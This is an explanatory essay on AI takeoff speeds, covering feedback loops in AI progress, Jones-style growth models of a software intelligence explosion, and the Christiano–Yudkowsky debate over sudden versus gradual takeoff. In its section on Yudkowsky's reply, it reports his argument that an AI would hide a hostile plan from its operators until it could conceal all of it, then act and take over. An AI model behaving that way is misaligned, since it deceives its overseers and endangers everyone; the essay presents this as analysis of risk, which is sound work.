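# Self-reinforcing AI progress and the prospect of a sudden takeoff

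## What a takeoff is and which feedback loops could drive one

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. Researchers' estimates of how long it would last range from days to decades. Better AI helps produce the next improvement in AI, which then helps produce another. Much of the disagreement is about whether such feedback loops could become strong enough to make AI capabilities, and then the economy, accelerate suddenly.

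The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He had already used the word in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), about an explosive development in science, though there he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. (He thought it "odds on" that it had none, and guessed 1978 for the whole affair.)

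### Four feedback loops

In the research loop, AI helps with AI research by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This work produces better algorithms and training data, which a company uses to train a new model that is a better researcher than the old one. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes less time. Some loops are shorter still, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For example, an AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out soon, because the model inside the scaffold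 stays the same.

In the investment loop, better AI raises revenue and investors' expectations, companies spend the resulting money on chips, data and staff, and these produce better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists on when AI progress would accelerate by itself, calls it self-evident that this already happens at the level of single firms. It adds that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and less on current revenue. Companies can therefore raise money before they have the customers, but making and housing the chips takes many months, or years if existing factories are full.

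In the talent loop, AI's success draws more researchers into the field, and their work produces further success. A doctorate takes around five years, so the supply of newly trained people responds slowly. Individual companies can grow much faster by hiring people who already have the skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than universities could have trained new people. Some of these hires add to the field, such as physicists who switch to AI, while others only move between AI employers.

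The chip loop has two parts with different delays. AI can improve chip designs, but Forethought estimates that manufacturers would then need many months to fit the new technology into their factories and print a stock of new chips. AI and robots could also build more chip factories, but a new factory takes years. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades.

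Forethought expects AI to take over these jobs in order of their delays, shortest first. AI research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. Chip design is also mostly desk work, but its experiments are physical, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies. To build and run factories, AI would also need advanced robotics.

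### What "sudden" can mean

People use the word for at least three different things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

One meaning is a jump above the earlier trend. For example, an ability that had improved by a tenth every year might double with a single new model. This meaning depends on how large the step is compared with what people would have expected from past progress.

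Another is a short passage from modest to full automation, with or without a jump on the way. The usual measure comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Cognitive task" covers any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes some of a plumber's work and nearly all of an accountant's. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and would find it profitable to do so. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks.

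Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of a takeoff, and with one of 50%, AI might already have transformed the world by then. World output was about $100 trillion when he wrote, and about half of it went to labour, so 20% of labour's share comes to roughly $10 trillion a year. The measure is hard to apply because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks and new ones keep appearing.

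The last meaning is a break in economic growth. The usual test comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI's future, states it precisely. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same goes for eight years before two, and so on. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at around 3%, which doubles it in a little over two decades, so even growth in Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any in living memory. AI Impacts looked for historical periods that would have failed the test and found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming.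 The data for both are very thin.

Other authors use the same words for different timescales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He also measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas the period Davidson measures ends at about human-level AI.

A takeoff can be fast in one of the three senses but not in another. Progress can be very fast without any jumps, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. Davidson decided against using economic output as his main measure because AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere held output back. The reverse can also happen. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and barely affect total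 output until it is about to dominate it. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stands still. After four and a half years, the whole economy has grown by only half. It then doubles within the next twelve months, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

### Linear, exponential and faster

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage each year, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, so every doubling takes the same time. It grows faster than exponentially when the percentage itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

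The last case is the interesting one for AI, because computing power and algorithms have been improving roughly exponentially for years without any runaway. Acceleration in this sense means the growth rate itself goes up. Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure, though. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds.

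In some models, faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord retells a toy example from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then run twice as fast themselves. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and after four years speed is infinite. Nobody expects that to happen literally. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a trip always takes at least, say, a week, growth can still be faster than exponential for a long time, but it never becomes infinite.

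### A model of AI research

Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much research it takes to get the next improvement. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this in 1995, for technology in general, and much recent work on AI takeoff starts from it:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency: how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. If the requirement halves, A doubles. To take an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 through better algorithms. On that measure A rose 700-fold, or about two and a half times a year. Ȧ ("A-dot") is the speed at which A rises, and L is research effort, which at first means human researchers and later includes AI. The equation is easier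 to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

Ȧ / A = L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

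The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows, an effect also called "fishing out". When β is above zero, each advance makes the next one of the same percentage harder. If β is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady progress has taken more and more research.

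What counts for a takeoff is the ratio of the two, the return to research:

r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency, A, eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Doubling the effort speeds up progress at once, but harder problems then slow it down again, and in the long run A ends up r doublings above where it would otherwise have been. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, r is 0.5, and doubling the effort leaves A about 1.4 times as high. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and A ends up about 2.3 times as high.

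So far nothing feeds back, because people supply the research effort. Feedback enters when better algorithms raise L. Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. Let s be the elasticity of research effort to algorithmic efficiency. The loop then sustains its own acceleration when the return to research, multiplied by how strongly better algorithms raise research effort, exceeds one:

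r · s > 1

If L rises in proportion to A^s, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λs − β). This rate increases with A only if λs is larger than β, and dividing by β gives the condition λs/β > 1. Cunningham and colleagues split s into two links, from better algorithms to more capable AI and from more capable AI to more research, because researchers can try to measure each separately.

The condition is simplest when AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers, so s is 1 and r only has to be above 1. This kind of acceleration is called a software-only intelligence explosion, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could be strong enough to cause one. Ord notes that in this simple version the AI researchers become more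 numerous but no smarter, which makes the model something of a lower bound. While people still do part of the work, s is smaller. If s were 0.5, r would have to be above 2.

### Why a loop is not enough

The product r · s is the strength of the loop. Better AI produces better AI whether that strength is 0.5 or 1.2. At 0.5, one doubling of research effort leads to half a further doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth. Including the first doubling, the series adds up to two, so the feedback magnifies the original push and then fades. At 1.2, the successive steps are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 doublings, and they keep growing.

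The table shows how long each doubling of A takes with the values of λ and β above, assuming AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Loop of strength 0.5 | Loop of strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 17 months | 11.2 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 48 months | 9.1 months |
| 10th | about 23 years | 6.4 months |

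Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified because his argument lacks a premise about returns. His machine can design a better machine, and that one a better one still, but the steps may become smaller or slower each time. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a version of the missing premise as the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the more intelligent designer can build. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Chalmers and treats the size of these returns as an open problem. Yudkowsky himself expects an explosion, so one can accept the gap in Good's argument and still believe his conclusion.

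The table also shows that a strength above one need not be dramatic. At 1.2, with these values, the doubling time takes about seven and a half years to fall by half. How fast things go depends on the delays as well, and Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It went that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came late. Had they all come at once, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. (The parallel is loose: a factor above one gives exponential growth in a reactor, but faster-than-exponential growth in the research loop, where the factor applies to doublings.)

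The strength of a feedback loop can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than with others, which could produce a growth spurt that ends when the parts it can't improve become the bottleneck. Some parts have little room left for improvement. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, further research can at most double it.

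Loops can also reinforce each other. When better AI raises output or revenue, and the money buys more chips and data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops' strengths can be added together, provided investment rises in step with output. A research loop of 0.5 and an economic loop of 0.6 would each fade alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 means that together they would not. Chip production would still slow the combined loop, because even at three months a round, the research loop could complete a dozen rounds in the time it takes to build one chip factory.

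## The case for a sudden takeoff through automated AI research

People who expect a sudden takeoff mostly base their case on the research loop. It has the shortest delays of the four loops and needs no new factories, because better algorithms run on chips that companies already own. They claim that once AI can do all of an AI researcher's job, several years of progress could happen in one year or much less.

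### Yudkowsky's early argument

Yudkowsky made this case in 2008, in a series of blog posts for a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected that AI would at some point take only weeks or hours to pull far ahead of everyone, rather than years or decades.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that an AI that redesigns AI would differ from earlier sources of progress because it would improve its own ability to make improvements. Natural selection gave our ancestors better brains without becoming more effective itself, and people later used those brains to develop science and technology without redesigning the brain. Progress was steady or accelerating even though the process driving it stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds back on itself so directly should either stall or accelerate explosively. Steady growth would require diminishing returns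 of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

In the growth model, progress keeps a steady pace indefinitely only if the return to research, r, is exactly 1. This is Yudkowsky's keyhole, and he is right about the very long run. Over shorter periods the keyhole is wider, because if r is only a little above or below 1, the pace changes so slowly that it would look steady for years.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds evidence from human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet humans have produced far more than four times as much technology. Natural selection also kept favouring bigger brains for a few million years, so the benefits of extra brain can't have diminished quickly. This is decent evidence that extra intelligence is useful. It is much weaker evidence about r, which depends on how much research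 it takes to produce the extra intelligence, because nobody knows how to convert a million years of natural selection into researcher-years.

Another of the 2008 arguments looks stronger now. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might jump ahead by using computing power that already exists, which he called an overhang. There were no data centres full of AI chips in 2008, but a company that automated its research today would already own the hardware to run its AI researchers.

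### A workforce on existing chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the argument its current form. They start from the point when AI can do all the research and engineering at a leading AI company. The company can then run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, so research effort jumps at once. These researchers make the algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them, or better ones. Progress keeps accelerating if this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Based on how past efficiency gains had responded to research effort, Eth and Davidson thought this was plausible, though the estimates of r are very uncertain.

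*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes much the same case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper shows how far the argument has spread, but it is not an independent check on it because Eth and Davidson are also authors.

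Chan and colleagues estimate how much automation could increase research effort. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a working day for a person. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

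The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also assumes that these AIs would use all the chips on which OpenAI runs its models, leaving none for customers. The gain in speed would be much smaller than the gain in numbers. With λ at 0.6, ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 250 times as fast, and waiting for chips to run their experiments would slow them further.

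The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from this trend that by mid-2028 AI would be able to do research projects that take a person several months. They take full automation of AI research within a few years seriously but don't treat it as certain.

### Growth on a fixed stock of chips

The jump in research effort happens only once. To see whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards, suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Let C be the computing power on which it runs its AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency:

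L = C · A

Putting this into the equation for AI research gives

Ȧ = (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Since C doesn't change, Ȧ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate, Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for three cases in which the first doubling takes four months.

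| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.11 times | 0.93 times | 0.71 times |
| 10th doubling | 10 months | 2.1 months | 5 days |
| 20th doubling | 29 months | 1.1 months | 4 hours |
| Total time for A to rise a thousandfold | 67 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| Total time for A to rise a millionfold | 21 years | 45 months | 14 months |
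| Total time for endlessly many doublings | no limit | about 60 months | about 14 months |

The bottom row comes from adding up the doubling times. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 0.71 times as long as the last, the total is 4 + 2.8 + 2 + 1.4 and so on, which never exceeds 4/(1 − 0.71), or about 14 months. With a factor of 0.93, the limit is about 60 months. On paper, A reaches infinity when the limit is reached. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last and the total has no limit, so progress continues forever but keeps slowing down.

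The cases with r at 1.2 and at 2 both count as a software-only intelligence explosion, but progress would accelerate much faster in the second. With r at 2, efficiency has to double only twice before the pace of progress doubles, compared with ten times when r is 1.2.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. This matters for the headline calculation by Chan and colleagues, who find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and take averages of published estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to square with researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes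 about three years. (On the other hand, their calculation starts at today's pace and so leaves out the initial jump from all those new researchers.)

It is also somewhat unclear what A stands for. The step L = C · A is most natural when A measures how efficiently a company can *run* a model, because halving the compute needed per copy lets it run twice as many copies. Existing estimates of r mostly use the compute needed to *train* a model to a given level. If training gets more efficient, the company gets a smarter model from the same chips, and there is no obvious way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion and call the assumption potentially questionable. The error could go in either direction. They point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case a count of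 researchers understates what better models would add.

### How many years of progress could fit into one

The equation leaves out the limit on how far real algorithms can improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore estimated how much progress would happen before software reached its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from additional chips, but in their scenario all the progress has to come from software.

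They made three main assumptions. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it had recently been. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also had to guess how far software can improve. A simulation then drew many combinations of these numbers and counted how often each result came up.

The distance to the limits is the weakest of the three. In its related work on types of intelligence explosion, Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times as efficient, or 12 factors of ten. Five of those would reduce the computing power needed for human-level AI from 10^29 operations, which Forethought expects the first such system to need, to roughly 10^24, its estimate for a human's lifetime of learning. The other seven are improvements beyond the human brain. A co-author of Davidson and Houlden's paper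 explained in a comment that the estimate came from asking various people for guesses and having others review the results. The co-author accepted that the range should have been much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

They think a three-year leap is 60% likely, even though Forethought gives only about even odds that the software loop would accelerate at all, because the initial jump in speed can produce much of the progress. Take the case from the table with r at 0.8, in which progress slows down, and suppose that automation first makes progress eight times as fast, so that the first doubling takes half a month. A would still double about 12 times in the first year, which would have taken four years at the old pace of three doublings a year. So evidence that r is below 1 would count against a runaway process, but not against several years of progress in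 one.

The best-known forecast of this kind, and a more extreme one, is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its takeoff forecast has four stages: an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, one that outdoes the best AI researchers, one that is far better than those researchers, and one that is far better than people at every cognitive task. For each gap between stages, *AI 2027* estimates how long people would need to cross it without AI's help, then divides that time by how much AI would be speeding up research by then. It puts the speed-up at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times for the four stages. Multipliers like these shrink decades of human work to months or weeks, and in the scenario AI goes from the first stage to the last between March and December 2027. Nearly all of that speed comes from the multipliers, which are the forecasters'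 own estimates.

The authors have since changed their dates more than once. Their later AI Futures Model predicted that programming would be automated several years later than they had first forecast, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo again expected superintelligence in 2027. He now puts the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. His opponent in that debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, puts it at about 20%. They agreed that this difference is not huge and that the world needs a plan at either probability.

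### Ord's objection: improvement comes in generations

When r is 2, the twentieth doubling takes four hours. Ord objects to such results because the equation treats improvement as continuous, so a gain made in one second speeds up research in the next. In reality, somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the new model to work. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

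Unless the rounds keep shrinking towards zero length, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A never reaches infinity, however fast the gains grow. For example, if Ȧ is proportional to A², the continuous equation makes A infinite by a finite date. If the same rule is applied in steps of fixed length, A grows with an exponent that itself grows exponentially, but it remains finite at every date.

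In Solomonoff's example, the line becomes vertical because the rounds shrink from 2 years to 1 year to ½ a year and so on. The size of the gains hardly matters. Ord shows that the computers wouldn't need to double in speed each round, provided the gains add up without limit. But the rounds have to shrink fast enough. If they took 1 year, then ½, ⅓ and ¼, they would shrink toward zero, but their total length would still grow without limit.

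Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than six months. The rounds then take two years, one year, and six months each after that. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed quadruples every year.

Ord thinks such a floor is likely, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time. He describes a plausible scenario in which progress first speeds up as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a constant but much higher percentage rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. On this view, growth is by default faster than exponential for a while but never approaches a vertical line, a pattern that is impossible in the simple continuous equation.

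Most of the case for a sudden takeoff still holds despite this. In the example with r at 2, if each generation doubles A but none can take less than a month, A rises a thousandfold in about 16 months instead of 13, and a millionfold in a little over two years instead of 14 months. The second delay is large, but not large enough to be reassuring. Ord himself warns that even a one-time tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration afterwards, would bring a decade of progress every year.

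The objection is a bigger problem for attempts at prediction. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Fitting the simple equation to these figures would predict that capability becomes infinite within a finite time, but if the pattern continued, that would never happen. Whether an explosion keeps going depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached yet. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion only over the range of capability in which somebody has measured r.

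### Retraining and data

A more practical version of the same worry is that training runs take time. If every new generation needs a three-month run from scratch, having AI researchers that come up with ideas in an afternoon may not help much.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that retraining would slow an explosion but wouldn't prevent one. The argument relies on the fact that if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time.

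Suppose that efficiency has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. When r is 2, two doublings become three, and by the same reasoning the 14 months become about 19. All this assumes that a company can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips. Forethought concedes that retraining could slow progress much more if this isn't possible.

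The note also includes a simple simulation, in which the delay is much longer. The simulation starts just after a 100-day training run has produced the first AI to automate research. Algorithms at first double in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as when the note appeared. Under middling assumptions, the explosion takes about 5 months if new ideas take effect instantly and about 16 months if the model needs continual retraining. If the first run lasted only 30 days, the 16 months fall to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter by then.

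The two results differ because the first calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the simulation assumes that automation arrives before they have done so. The more abruptly AI takes over research, the more retraining slows progress.

Neither calculation includes improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as fine-tuning, better tools or cheaper ways of running a model. These could make an explosion faster, but nobody knows how far they could go. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the steps that simply take time, and note that nobody has direct evidence of how much they would slow progress.

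Data might be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that better software can achieve the same capabilities with less data as well as less computing power, so an explosion doesn't need an ever larger supply of data.

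It does need better data, however, which is harder to get around. Companies now get much of their best data from people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate how to do a task. Once AI is better than the experts, their demonstrations no longer help, and AI has to produce better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from what works, can already produce better data than people.

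That method works best where a computer can check the result quickly. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research suits it fairly well, because an AI can change a training method, run a test and see whether the change helped. In biology, an AI may have to wait for slow, noisy and expensive experiments. This suggests an explosion could go far in AI research and programming while other fields lag behind.

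### Patel's change of mind

Progress in fields with checkable answers also changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. For a year and a half he had argued that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, as he recalls in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

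In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He had spent three months debating the question and watching AI's progress in verifiable domains. During that time AI had been solving famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and he came to think that AI research would go the same way. He also points to evidence that AI is already speeding up progress inside AI companies.

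Patel also predicts that automated research will compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in *every* field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. The success in mathematics is weaker evidence for this part of the forecast, which requires the research loop to stay strong without people and the resulting AI to be good at work that computers can't grade.

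## The case for a fast takeoff without a sudden jump

Some people expect AI to transform the world within a few years but doubt that the change will be sudden. They think AI will change the economy well before it can do everything, and that the money it earns will pay for further improvements. They also expect several feedback loops to speed up together, including slow ones such as building chip factories. The takeoff would then happen in visible stages.

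Robin Hanson argued for gradual change in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having since taken over that side. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

### A worse version comes first

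Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. So before anyone has an AI that can do every job, someone will have one that can do many jobs passably. That AI will be valuable, so many investors and researchers will enter the field before the fully capable one exists. By the time that system arrives, its makers will have rivals with similar systems, and people will already have made the easy improvements.

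Christiano expects weaker AI to radically transform the world before very powerful AI exists, so very powerful AI would arrive "in a world where everything is already going crazy". His opponents imagine it arriving in a world much like that of 2018, except that one group is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Christiano answers the argument from the research loop in the same way. He argues that before there is an AI that improves itself quickly, there will be a worse one that improves itself slowly, so the loop won't start suddenly. Similarly, he argues that a company won't suddenly leap ahead by making a trained model bigger, because somebody will have trained a smaller version first.

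The argument is good but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how long the worse version will be around. That could be ten years or two weeks. If the research loop is strong enough, AI could pass through every intermediate stage in order, but too quickly for anyone to sell products based on them. Christiano needs the early stages to last for years, and the argument shows only that they will exist.

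Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If a slightly worse AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless, and nearly all the value will arrive with the last improvement. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. An ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes, whereas AI companies try to make their products useful at every stage.

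Events have favoured Christiano on this point. Language models that could not do any job in full have still found paying customers, and the prospect of more has attracted huge investment.

### How often technologies jump

If worse versions normally come first, big jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts spent several years looking for them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the project examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly advanced some measure of technology, all at once, by more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

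The sample of 37 trends is heavily biased toward jumps, so the ten events found in it don't imply a one-in-four chance of one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that AI Impacts began with cases people had suggested because they looked abrupt. It dropped the weak candidates, collected data on the others, kept those with more than ten years of unexpected progress, and ran a last round of checks to identify the large and robust jumps. The post's own list of 50 technologies contains 12 with big jumps. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, and the post suggests that even this may be too high.

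One of the ten events is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far bigger than any ship before it. It was a commercial failure, so its jump in size did not bring the jump in usefulness that Christiano's argument concerns.

Nuclear weapons are an exception to gradual progress, and Christiano calls them the biggest one. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so a bomb with too little uranium is a dud, and bombs don't improve gradually from bad to good. Christiano writes that he would be fairly convinced of a sudden takeoff if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a jump. He hadn't found any that were, though he suspected he was missing whatever really persuaded the other side.

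A base rate of 8% or less is decent evidence against a jump far above the earlier trend, but hardly any evidence against a steep, continuous takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Christiano's answer

In 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online discussion with him. He agreed that there is always some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was very close to that point but still useless as a source of power.

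Yudkowsky forecast that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI became overwhelmingly capable and killed everyone, with no intermediate period of 30% growth. He thinks regulation and habit keep economic output close to its trend, even when technology would allow much more. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining wait is for testing and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. An AI that could get around the institutions would avoid this delay, but he thinks it would also be nearly able to take over.

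He also argued that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95% of a hostile plan would have strong reason to wait, because its operators would notice the other 5%. Once it could hide the whole plan, it would act, so a small improvement in skill would have enormous consequences.

Much of the discussion was about AlphaGo, the program that the company DeepMind used to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky pointed out that it broke the trend in computer Go even though it contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind invested heavily in it, and one would expect rapid progress when a rich company enters a neglected field. Chess programs, which people had worked on for decades, improved more steadily.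 General-purpose AI is worth far more than either game, so Christiano expected companies to find the easy gains early.

This is a better reply to the example than to the general point. Heavy investment makes it less likely that someone will find an easy gain everyone else has missed. But it doesn't remove thresholds in the task itself, such as the point at which operators can no longer detect a plan, and it doesn't make regulators approve vaccines faster.

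Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view ought to imply different predictions about the next few years, and pressed him for bets. They eventually found one on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by a factor of two, since both had thought it unlikely. It is also stronger evidence that AI progress is fast than that it comes in a sudden jump.

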